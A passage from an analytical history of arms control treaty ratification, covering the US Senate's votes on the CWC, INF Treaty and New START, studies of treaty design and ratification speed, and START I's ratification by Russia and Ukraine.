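Accounts differ on how close the treaty had been to passing. According to the *Bulletin*'s editorial, it had well over two-thirds support until Dole's letter arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Shelves Vote on Chemical Arms* reported that it had been losing support gradually and that opponents had at least 25 of the 34 votes needed to block it. Both could be true, as 25 opponents would still have left up to 75 senators in favour.

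Hungary's ratification seven weeks later meant that the convention would start on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. Another postponement by the Senate now had a definite consequence, and the administration built its case on that. Nicholas Burns, the State Department's spokesman, said on 4 November that a country ratifying late would have to accept decisions made without it, while prompt ratification would guarantee the United States a seat on the Executive Council. John Holum, who directed the government's arms control agency, warned the same day that chemical companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. President Bill Clinton, newly re-elected, wrote to the Republican leaders of both houses on 12 November that ratification must be a top priority in early 1997.

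Opponents replied that the deadline was not real. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called it "artificial" and pointed out that the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. He was right about the law, since under Article XXI a ratification deposited in May would have taken effect in June. Ratifying late did risk losing some export business, as well as influence over the new organisation in its first weeks, when it would be making decisions that were hard to reopen. But these losses would probably have been small if the delay had lasted only a few weeks.

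On 17 April the Senate agreed unanimously to hold the vote the following week (Clinton's *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997)). The resolution of ratification came to the floor with 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House and the Senate had already agreed on. Senators struck out the other five in separate votes. The resolution passed on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton ratified the convention the next day, and the United States was a party when the convention entered into force on 29 April.

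The Senate voted five days before the deadline, after having the treaty for three and a half years, and that timing was probably not a coincidence. But the election was also over, so Republicans no longer had a candidate to protect, and the administration had agreed to 28 conditions after long negotiations with senators. The deadline probably affected when the Senate voted more than how it voted. It gave the treaty's supporters a reason to demand a vote by a certain day and both sides a reason to finish bargaining.

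Russia faced the same date but did not ratify in time. On 25 April, the day after the Senate's vote, the Duma postponed ratification until later in the year because of what it called very difficult economic conditions, RFE/RL (1997) reported. The Russian government supported the convention, but its plan for destroying the stockpile would cost an estimated $3.3 billion, and a seat on the Executive Council would not help pay for it.

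The other states did not speed up much at first either. The first 65 ratifications had arrived at an average of one every 21 days, and from 31 October to 15 April, when SIPRI counted 74, they arrived at one every 18 days. Ratifications may have sped up at the very end, because RFE/RL reported on 25 April that slightly more than half of the signatories had ratified, which would be over 80. But the counts are inconsistent, and the Congressional Research Service has the United States as only the 75th state to ratify.

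The American episode still shows that an approaching start date can put pressure on a state to ratify, which the NPT's clause could not do. Article IX made American ratification a condition of entry into force, so in 1968 the Senate could put the NPT aside without any risk that the treaty would start without the United States. Naming a state in this way guarantees that it will be a party from the beginning, but removes the pressure of a deadline. The CWC's waiting period also mattered. Without it, the treaty would have entered into force on the day Hungary ratified, before anyone could use the approaching date to persuade the Senate.

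### Whether treaty design affects the speed of ratification

Two histories can show how a clause worked, but finding out whether such effects are typical requires comparing many treaties and many states.

Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to ratify multilateral disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. They used survival analysis to estimate how features of the treaty and of the state affect the wait. Three of the treaty features describe what political scientists call legalization: obligation (how firmly the treaty binds its members), precision (how exactly it defines what they must do), and delegation (how much authority it gives to a third party, such as an inspectorate).

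States were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation and faster to join those with high precision and delegation. States engaged in rivalries were also slower. The evidence that alliances speed up ratification was statistically weak. By these findings, the CWC's strong obligations should have slowed ratification, while its detailed schedules of chemicals and its own inspectorate should have sped it up. The direction of an effect is not enough to estimate how many days a different design would save.

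Other work supports the result on rivalry. Karlas's conference paper *Multilateral arms control* used a similar method to follow 205 states and eight universal arms control treaties from 1963 to 2018. Democracies ratified sooner, and so did states whose political and institutional partners had mostly ratified already. External threats and possession of the weapons also affected the decision. In a later article on three treaties about inhumane conventional weapons, *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (2023), Karlas argues that an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification. This suggests that named-state conditions will be hard to meet, since the states negotiators most want to name usually have the weapons and the rivals.

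The result on precision is less secure. Spilker and Koubi's *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* examined 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It treated precise obligations, strong monitoring and enforcement, and dispute procedures as parts of a single quality, and found that countries were less likely to ratify treaties with more of it. The subject may explain the difference. A government giving up a weapon wants to be sure that its rivals are doing the same, so exact rules and inspectors may reassure it, while in an environmental treaty they may mainly make the consequences of falling short worse. The measurement may also explain it, because a single score for "hard" treaties cannot separate the effect of precision from that of obligation.

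In *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues calculated the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified, for each of 128 arms control agreements. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of mechanisms for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. This seems at first to contradict the idea that design matters at all. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which fits Onderco and Vignoli's result on delegation.

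The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint, so it deserves less weight than a full study. Its data include the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, with a gap of 100 percent, but that deal was a political commitment that no government was supposed to ratify. Some of the figures are also out of date. The gap for the Arms Trade Treaty is 25 percent in the database, but the current United Nations figures that the article itself cites show that 25 of 143 signatories, or about 17 percent, have yet to ratify. A result that is not significant also doesn't prove that there is no effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably drives the gap, but they base this on earlier literature and individual cases and did not test it with the database.

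Even taken at face value, the Uppsala result does not conflict with Onderco and Vignoli's, because the gap is the share of signatories that have not ratified, while Onderco and Vignoli measure how long ratification takes. The Outer Space Treaty has one of the larger gaps in the database, at 27 percent, yet it entered into force after only 256 days. The CWC took 1,567 days and now has almost no gap. In 2003, six years after it entered into force, about 14 percent of its signatories had not ratified. Only four of the 197 states that Karlas counts as able to join such treaties are now outside it. If a feature of a treaty made every state ratify three years later, the effect would show up clearly in a duration model but would eventually disappear from the gap.

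*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, deals directly with the entry-into-force clause and presents minimum participation rules as a way to make ratification easier. It starts from the premise that states hold back because they don't know whether others will cooperate. It describes the rules as provision-point mechanisms, a term from public goods experiments in which a project goes ahead only if total contributions reach a set amount. In the usual design, people get their money back if contributions fall short, so they run little risk of paying for a project that fails. A treaty threshold protects early ratifiers in much the same way.

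The evidence for this mechanism is fairly recent. In 2015, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* observed that almost all international environmental treaties had a minimum participation rule, but that little was known about how well such rules worked. Ratification of the CWC showed no sign of speeding up near the threshold, as one might expect it to if thresholds encourage states to ratify. The treaty had 63 ratifications in mid-September 1996 and took six more weeks to get the last two it needed, roughly its usual pace. But this is only one treaty, and a threshold's protection could just as well have encouraged the states that ratified early.

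Signatures are a poor guide to how soon a treaty will meet its threshold. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz looked at 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign but did not ratify more promptly. Elsig and Milewicz attribute this to diplomats having much less influence over domestic approval than over signature. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many of those states then took a long time to ratify it.

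For anyone drafting an entry-into-force clause, the average state's speed matters less than the speed of the last state whose ratification is required. Under a threshold like the CWC's, that is the 65th state to ratify, and slower governments have no effect on the start date. If the clause names the states that must ratify, it is the slowest of them. A design feature that speeds up most governments could therefore bring a treaty with a numerical threshold into force months earlier but make no difference to one that depends on named states.

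## The US Senate stage: why some treaties took months

A treaty between the United States and one other country can't enter into force until the US Senate has voted. The table below divides four fairly short lags into steps and gives the length of each step in days. For SALT I, it uses the dates of the ABM Treaty, the half of the package that needed the Senate's advice and consent.

| Treaty | Signature to transmittal | Transmittal to committee approval | Committee approval to Senate vote | Senate vote to entry into force | Lag | Senate vote |
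|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | 29 for the first two steps together | | 21 | 16 | 66 | 80–19 |
| SALT I, ABM Treaty (1972) | 18 | 38 | 13 | 61 | 130 | 88–2 |
| INF Treaty (1987–88) | 48 | 65 | 58 | 5 | 176 | 93–5 |
| New START (2010–11) | 35 | 126 | 97 | 45 | 303 | 71–26 |

The Senate had the INF Treaty for 123 of the 176 days between signing and entry into force, and New START for 223 of 303. Floor debate took less than two weeks in each case. Most of the Senate's time went to hearings, bargaining and waiting for a place on its schedule. Floor debate on the INF Treaty began almost seven weeks after the Foreign Relations Committee approved it, and debate on New START began almost three months after committee approval.

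### The Partial Test Ban: seven weeks to consent

American, British and Soviet negotiators opened their final talks on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text ten days later, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favourably on 3 September, as the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1963) records, and the Senate consented on 24 September, 50 days after the signing. President John F. Kennedy signed the ratification on 7 October, and the treaty entered into force three days later.

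Nineteen senators voted against the Limited Test Ban Treaty, more than opposed SALT I and the INF Treaty combined. So a treaty with real opposition can win Senate approval in seven weeks if the Senate takes it up at once. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) called the debate "extensive and wide-ranging", though he had good reason to be polite about it. Senators also knew the subject well. Governments had been trying to agree on a test ban for eight years, according to the National Archives.

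### SALT I: two agreements, two routes

The two SALT I agreements went through Congress differently. The Department of State (1972) advised Nixon to send the ABM Treaty to the Senate for advice and consent. It recommended a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement, which was meant to last only until the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty on missiles. A joint resolution needs only a simple majority, but it must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives. Nixon's message to Congress is dated 13 June, 18 days after the signing (U.S. Senate, *ABM treaty and interim agreement and associated protocol*, 1972).

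The Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously on 21 July. The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August, 69 days after it was signed, by 88 votes to 2. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, a US Army history, reports that the treaty's supporters were aiming for mid-August because the negotiators hoped to resume talks in October. The two dissenters, James Buckley and James Allen, thought it immoral to give up a means of defending the population against nuclear attack.

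The Interim Agreement had a lower threshold for approval but took longer. The House approved it on 18 August by 330 to 7 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972)). In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat with hawkish views on defence, proposed an amendment calling for equal limits in any later treaty. The amendment passed on 14 September by only 56 to 35 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972)), although the Senate approved the full resolution by 88 to 2. The House then had to accept the amendment, and did so on 25 September by 308 to 4 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972)). Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, day 127.

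The joint resolution on the Interim Agreement was ready 58 days after the Senate consented to the ABM Treaty. A joint resolution avoided the two-thirds vote in the Senate but also needed the approval of the House, and one amendment sent the text back there. The department's letter did not require the ABM Treaty to wait for the Interim Agreement, but the two governments brought both into force on 3 October.

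Delay mattered less here because both governments understood that, until the agreements took effect, neither would do anything the agreements prohibited without first giving notice that it did not intend to go ahead with them. This understanding also covered a missile defence site in Montana that the United States had begun building and that the treaty would not allow.

### The INF Treaty and the Moscow summit

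President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and Reagan sent it to the Senate on 25 January 1988, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Officials testified at more than 70 hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 to 2 and sent it to the full Senate on 30 March. Senate leaders scheduled the floor debate for 9 May.

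Three days before that date, the majority leader, Robert Byrd, postponed it for reasons reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*. Soviet technical experts had described tighter limits than the Americans understood on which containers inspectors could examine and how far into a site they could go. Senators also wanted a firm definition of a weapons delivery vehicle, assurance that the ban covered "futuristic" weapons, and a commitment to better surveillance satellites.

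The containers mattered because a Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, might leave the factory in a canister meant for the larger SS-25. The treaty permitted the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked much like the SS-20 and came from the same factory. Secretary of State George Shultz and his Soviet counterpart agreed in Geneva that American inspectors could X-ray the larger canisters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*. On 16 May Byrd said he was satisfied and cleared the schedule.

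A second dispute concerned who decides what a treaty means. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* explains that the administration had claimed the secret negotiating record of the ABM Treaty let it reinterpret the limits on testing space weapons that the Senate had approved in 1972. To prevent a repeat, Democrats added a condition that a president could not change the Senate's interpretation of the INF Treaty without the Senate's approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* calls it the Biden Condition, after Senator Joseph Biden. Arlen Specter, a Republican, tried twice to soften it and lost by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. Reagan had already ratified the treaty when he objected, in a message to the Senate on 10 June published by the Reagan Library (1988), that a condition of this kind could not alter the president's constitutional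 powers.

Reagan was due in Moscow on 29 May and wanted to exchange instruments of ratification there. Byrd repeated that the summit did not bind the Senate, but promised to do everything he could to speed up the process. When Jesse Helms and other conservatives stalled, Byrd prepared a vote to close debate. The Senate consented on 27 May, and the White House chief of staff prepared to take the papers to Moscow the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the instruments on 1 June.

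The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the summit the "forcing event" and describes fears that the presidential election would otherwise push the treaty into 1989. That may overstate the danger, since only five senators voted against the treaty. But the summit almost certainly shortened the last step, which took five days, compared with 45 for New START and 61 for SALT I. Even so, the Senate held up the debate for a week over inspections when the summit was less than a month away.

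### New START and the lame-duck vote

Two weeks before New START was signed, the Council for a Livable World predicted that the treaty could be ratified within five or six months of being negotiated if opponents did not try to delay it. The Senate did not vote until eight and a half months after the signing.

Obama sent New START to the Senate on 13 May 2010, along with a promise of $80 billion to modernise the American nuclear arsenal. Hearings began five days later. Republicans objected that the treaty ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many, and that it might restrict missile defence. John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, postponed its vote, which gave members the August recess to study the treaty. The committee approved it by 14 to 4 on 16 September, during a pre-election season that Collina's *Senate Committee Approves New START*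 describes as highly partisan. The Senate then went into recess.

Republicans made large gains in the elections on 2 November. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the party's second-ranking senator, was their negotiator on the treaty, and the administration had been in touch with him at least thirty times since August 2009. In mid-November the administration raised its offer to about $85 billion over ten years, but Kyl still withdrew his support.

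Obama could try for a vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress in January, when defeated and retiring members still have their seats. Otherwise he would have to wait for the new Senate. According to the Arms Control Association, his administration thought waiting could delay the treaty by six to twelve months or more, because it would go back to the committee, whose new members could ask for new hearings.

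Obama chose to seek a vote on New START in the lame-duck session. The administration kept its spending offer in place and won the support of another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty, and Obama wrote to the Senate that it would not limit missile defence. On 21 December senators voted 67 to 28 to close debate, with 11 Republicans in favour, The Moscow Times (2010) reported. The next day they approved the resolution by 71 to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it against their leaders' wishes, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*.

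*Duma Senate Logjam Revisited* (2012) notes that approval looked easy in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, because President Medvedev's allies held a majority there. The Duma's international affairs committee recommended New START on 8 July, before the US Senate committee voted, but the Duma waited for the Senate to vote first. On 3 November, the day after the American elections, the Duma committee withdrew its recommendation (Interfax, *Duma committee withdraws advice for okaying New START*). Its chairman, Konstantin Kosachyov, said that members needed time to study the conditions the American senators had attached, and that he doubted the next Senate would approve the treaty (Interfax, *Duma international committee to propose repeal of START ratification recommendation*).

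After the Senate's vote, Kosachyov said the Duma could technically approve the president's original draft the next day, The Moscow Times reported. Instead, the Duma held three readings rather than the one usual for a treaty. The extra readings added at least a month, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Ratification in Russia*. Both Russian chambers had still finished 35 days after the Senate. The Senate stage took up most of the 303 days because the Duma had chosen to go second.

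### Floor time and political capital

Opposition alone doesn't explain these delays. The Senate approved SORT, President George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia, by 95 votes to 0, but 286 days after its signing. It approved New START 258 days after signing, with 26 senators opposed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty after just 50 days, with 19 opposed.

Kelley and Pevehouse (2015) argue in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that treaties compete with other business for a fixed amount of Senate floor time. Routine business takes up much of that time, and any time spent on a treaty is unavailable for bills that voters may care about more. Presidents must also choose which causes to use their influence on. A treaty can therefore stall even when more than two-thirds of the Senate supports it, and a few determined opponents can make things worse by threatening to use up floor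 time. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, said in 2009 that leaders of both parties were reluctant to force votes on treaties for this reason.

Kelley and Pevehouse tested the theory on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, following them from 1967. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate then took another two years on average, but the time varied widely, and the slowest took 41 years. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the treaties. Kelley and Pevehouse used survival analysis to estimate what lengthened each stage.

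Kelley and Pevehouse's most surprising result is that presidents with more allies in Congress took longer to send treaties to the Senate. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of seats held by the president's party lengthened the wait for transmittal by about 25 percent, or a year. Popular presidents were slower too. Kelley and Pevehouse reason that a president who can pass domestic laws has better uses for the time.

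The Senate took about 40 percent longer on treaties that needed further legislation to carry them out, and about 40 percent longer in years without a presidential election. It approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. Congress passes fewer contentious domestic bills as a presidential election approaches, which leaves the Senate more time for treaties.

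The Senate put off the NPT and the CWC during the presidential campaigns of 1968 and 1996. Most treaties are obscure, and no candidate gains by attacking them, but a prominent arms treaty can become a campaign issue, and then spare floor time is little help. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties in presidential election years, but it did so in early August and late May, before the autumn campaign.

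The study is a limited guide to arms control. It excludes two-party treaties, including SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START. Most two-party treaties are routine agreements on matters such as tax and extradition, which the Senate often approves in batches. The study also infers the value of floor time from party strength, approval ratings and the calendar, and other factors may vary with those. Still, Senate records show leaders rationing time much as the theory supposes. On the day of the Jackson amendment, the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, announced that almost nothing committees reported after 15 September would reach the floor that session, according to the Congressional Record (1972).

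A deadline can persuade senators to vote sooner, because missing it would have consequences. The Moscow summit was the deadline for the INF Treaty, and the end of the old Congress was the deadline for New START.

### The ratification premium

Presidents can also win support for a treaty by offering something in return, usually extra military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that presidents with a reputation as doves have to offer more than hawks do.

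Their argument rests on a model in which most senators can't tell whether the other country will keep its side of a treaty, but the president can. Each politician weighs money spent at home against strength abroad:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and g is how much the politician cares about relative strength. Hawks have a high g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.15 and f is 0.10, and that a treaty would cut each by 0.05.

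| | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president wants the treaty only if the adversary will comply, while a dovish president prefers it to no treaty even if the adversary cheats. Senators can therefore infer that a hawk who signs expects compliance, but they can infer much less when a dove signs.

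The dove therefore needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, ideally a senator who is an expert on defence and more hawkish than most colleagues. That senator can ask for something in return. In the model, the other senators can still learn from the endorsement because they see what the expert received for it, and a hawkish expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one.

Kreps and her colleagues compare a treaty under Nixon with one under Carter, and a treaty under Bush with one under Obama. To win over the military chiefs, Nixon agreed to spend more on a new submarine and a new bomber, but Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. Carter negotiated over a larger defence budget for SALT II, which never reached a vote. Bush got SORT through with hardly any concessions, while Obama offered $80 billion and then $85 billion for New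 START. Kreps and her colleagues think the two treaties' terms were similar enough that New START should have passed as easily as SORT if only the terms mattered.

The four cases fit the pattern but are too few to establish it. The size of a premium also depends on what the president would have done anyway. Obama accepted that the arsenal needed modernising but indicated that $85 billion was more than he preferred, so only part of it was a concession. The money was mainly meant to win over Kyl, and it failed to do so. In the model, a moderate senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such motive, so the model can't separate principle from party politics.

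The premium doesn't translate neatly into time, either. Bush paid almost nothing for SORT and waited four weeks longer than Obama did for consent.

### Whether the Senate is meant to be slow

Many conservatives think the treaty procedure is working properly when the Senate is slow. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* traces the Senate's insistence on changing treaties back to the Jay Treaty of 1794 with Britain, when senators demanded the removal of an article restricting trade with the West Indies. Both governments agreed, and the treaty went ahead without it.

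The INF Treaty is the best modern support for this view. The Senate found flaws that the administration had not noticed when it submitted the treaty, and the two governments corrected the inspection rules before either was bound by them. Getting the Soviets to agree to X-ray inspections would probably have been harder after the treaty entered into force.

In 2010 conservatives also argued that a lame-duck Senate should not vote on New START. *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions*, a Heritage paper by Spalding and Leutheuser (2010), argued that such a vote would ignore the message of the November elections. It listed 34 major treaties since 1940, none of which the Senate had approved in a lame-duck session. New START then became the first arms control treaty approved in one, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*.

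But this precedent was weaker than it sounds. The Senate approved 19 of those 34 treaties between 1955 and 1993, when, by their own count, Congress held only four lame-duck sessions. With so few opportunities, the absence of a treaty vote is poor evidence that senators were observing a rule. The argument about consent doesn't depend on the precedent, but only about a third of Senate seats come up at each election, so most of the senators voting in December would still be there in January. Waiting for the new senators would have meant repeating the committee's vote and perhaps some of its hearings.

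In *Russia's Duma Decision to Delay Consideration of New START*, also written for Heritage, Spring and Cohen (2010) argued that the Senate could take its time because the Duma's committee was delaying. But the committee was delaying partly because of doubts about the Senate, and if each chamber treats the other's hesitation as a reason to wait, neither has to vote.

On 2 December, Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, argued for a vote in the Congressional Record (2010). The Senate had considered the treaty for nearly eight months, held more than 20 hearings with more than 31 witnesses, and asked the administration 900 questions. Waiting also prolonged a gap in inspections, since those under START I had ended a year earlier and the United States could not inspect Russian warheads until the new treaty took effect. On the last day, Johnny Isakson, a Republican, thanked the committee's leaders for an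 accommodating process, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

The INF Treaty and New START support different conclusions about delay. Checking the INF Treaty's inspection rules delayed the debate by about a week and improved the treaty. Most of the formal scrutiny of New START was over by 16 September, and the next 97 days went mainly to an election and a negotiation over spending. Conservatives could fairly reply that the state of the arsenal affects whether cutting it is safe. That would justify the negotiation, but it had already lasted more than a year by September.

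### Whether consent has become harder

The table below shows how many votes each treaty had beyond the two-thirds it needed.

| Year of vote | Treaty | President | Vote | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 14 |
| 1969 | NPT | Nixon (Republican) | 83–15 | 17 |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 28 |
| 1988 | INF Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 27 |
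| 1992 | START I | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 | 27 |
| 1996 | START II | Clinton (Democrat) | 87–4 | 26 |
| 1997 | CWC | Clinton (Democrat) | 74–26 | 7 |
| 2003 | SORT | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 31 |
| 2010 | New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 6 |

The two smallest margins came after 1996, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48. Most of the change came from Republicans. According to Kreps and colleagues, 91 percent of Republicans who voted supported the INF Treaty and 88 percent supported START I, compared with 7 percent for the CTBT and 32 percent for New START.

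The Senate still approved SORT by a large majority in 2003, but the treaty was modest and the president was a Republican. All three difficult votes since 1996 came under Democratic presidents. So consent has probably become harder for Democratic presidents to get. There is no sign that it has become harder for Republicans, though there is little evidence either way. The Senate has not voted on a nuclear arms treaty with Russia since New START.

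These margins may also make consent look easier than it is, because presidents choose what to submit. In the model, growing polarisation raises the premium Democratic presidents face, and some will decide it is too high. They may settle for a smaller treaty or use an executive agreement, and the difficulty would not show up as a narrow vote in either case.

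## Ratification by the other parties: START I, Russia and China

About 65 percent of the 1,223 days between START I's signature and its entry into force came after the U.S. Senate consented to it, so the Senate was not the main obstacle. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) records that the Senate consented by 93 votes to 6 on 1 October 1992, 428 days after signature. The treaty entered into force 795 days later.

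The Soviet Union, one of the two signatories, had broken up by the time of that vote. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December that year. About 70 percent of the Soviet strategic weapons that START I covered were in Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rest were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were now independent countries.

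### How a two-party treaty came to have five parties

*The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Ukraine, reports that in January 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, an American under secretary of state, suggested two ways to save the treaty. The United States and Russia could sign a protocol alone and leave Russia to settle matters with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, or all five countries could sign. Russia preferred the first option, but the other three wanted the second, and Ukraine in particular wanted recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union. The United States gave Russia time to make the first option work, but by early April American officials were pursuing the second.

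The United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992, 297 days after START I was signed. It made the four former Soviet republics parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union. Under Article VI, in the text published as Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), each of the four had to exchange instruments of ratification with the United States. The treaty would enter into force on the date of the last exchange, so any of the five could block it by not ratifying.

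Article V of the protocol committed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". The protocol did not make this a condition for entry into force, but Russia did. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that on the day of the signing, Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev suggested in a written statement that Russia would delay ratification until the other three had joined. Secretary of State James Baker was clearly displeased, but a senior American official said the situation might never arise.

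On 4 November, Russia's parliament, then called the Supreme Soviet, approved START I on condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the other three had met all their Lisbon obligations, including joining the NPT, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1995). PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024) adds that the three also had to reach agreements with Russia on carrying out START I.

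Russia had a good reason for its condition. START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads but did not ban them, so a successor state might have ratified it and still tried to keep some of its weapons, as Ukraine's parliament later did.

The table shows when each parliament approved START I and when the three smaller successor states joined the NPT. The figures in brackets are days since the signing.

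| Country | Parliament approved START I | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2 July 1992 (337) | 14 February 1994 (929) |
| United States | 1 October 1992 (428) | Already a party |
| Russia | 4 November 1992 (462), with a condition | Already a party |
| Belarus | 4 February 1993 (554) | 22 July 1993 (722) |
| Ukraine | 18 November 1993 (841), with conditions; 3 February 1994 (918), without them | 5 December 1994 (1,223) |

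### Ukraine's two ratifications

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Soon after independence, officers of the missile army based there told the government that keeping a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, and that many of the warheads and missiles would wear out by the end of the decade. Pifer suggests the government may have kept this review quiet to protect its bargaining position. It accepted that it would give up the weapons, but it wanted security assurances, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and acceptable terms for dismantling them.

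Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle this between themselves. Yuri Dubinin, who led the Russian delegation, describes the talks in *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* (Dubinin, 2018). His counterpart, Yuri Kostenko, had said beforehand that the talks could last another 20 or 30 years, and opened them in January 1993 by claiming that Ukraine had a right to own the warheads. Dubinin replied that Russia could not accept this because the NPT forbade it to transfer nuclear weapons or help a non-nuclear state obtain them. In September the two presidents announced a deal at Massandra in Crimea, but it collapsed almost at once amid a dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to hand over "all" its warheads.

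Dubinin believed Russia and Ukraine would have reached an agreement on their own, but Ukrainian officials strongly disagreed. The United States, which had mostly left the negotiating to Moscow and Kyiv, now became a full participant.

On 18 November 1993 Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, approved START I with 13 reservations. The resolution, published in translation by the Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993), rejected Article V of the Lisbon Protocol and claimed the nuclear weapons as state property. It committed Ukraine to eliminating only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads. Ukraine would exchange instruments of ratification only after it had received security guarantees, aid and compensation. The Rada also ignored an appeal by President Leonid Kravchuk to apply the treaty to all the missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

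The Russian government called the Rada's resolution unacceptable and demanded "genuine, not fictitious, ratification" in a statement that its UN ambassador circulated (Vorontsov, 1993, *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). But a former Ukrainian diplomat later pointed out that the Rada had in effect listed the issues that had to be settled before the treaty could enter into force. The negotiators settled most of them within two months.

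American officials used President Clinton's January visit to Moscow as a deadline, much as the 1988 summit had served for the INF Treaty. Clinton, Kravchuk and Boris Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement there on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in them, at least $175 million in American aid for dismantling, and security assurances once it had joined the NPT and START I was in force. Kravchuk also promised to finish the transfers by 1 June 1996, but he did so in a private letter because announcing the date would have caused him trouble at home. American officials made the assurances a political commitment because neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to send a second treaty to the Senate.

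On 3 February the Rada approved START I again, this time by 260 votes to 3 and without the conditions. In the resolution, which the United Nations published, the Rada withdrew the objection to Article V and told the government to exchange instruments. But it did not pass a bill on joining the NPT.

From then on, only Russia's condition kept the treaty from entering into force. Of the 795 days after American consent, 490 were therefore spent waiting for a Ukrainian ratification the others could accept, and 305 waiting for Ukraine to join the NPT. For the first 11 of those 305 days, Kazakhstan had yet to join too. This division is approximate, because Ukraine was bargaining over START I and the NPT together, and might have bargained differently over START I without Russia's condition.

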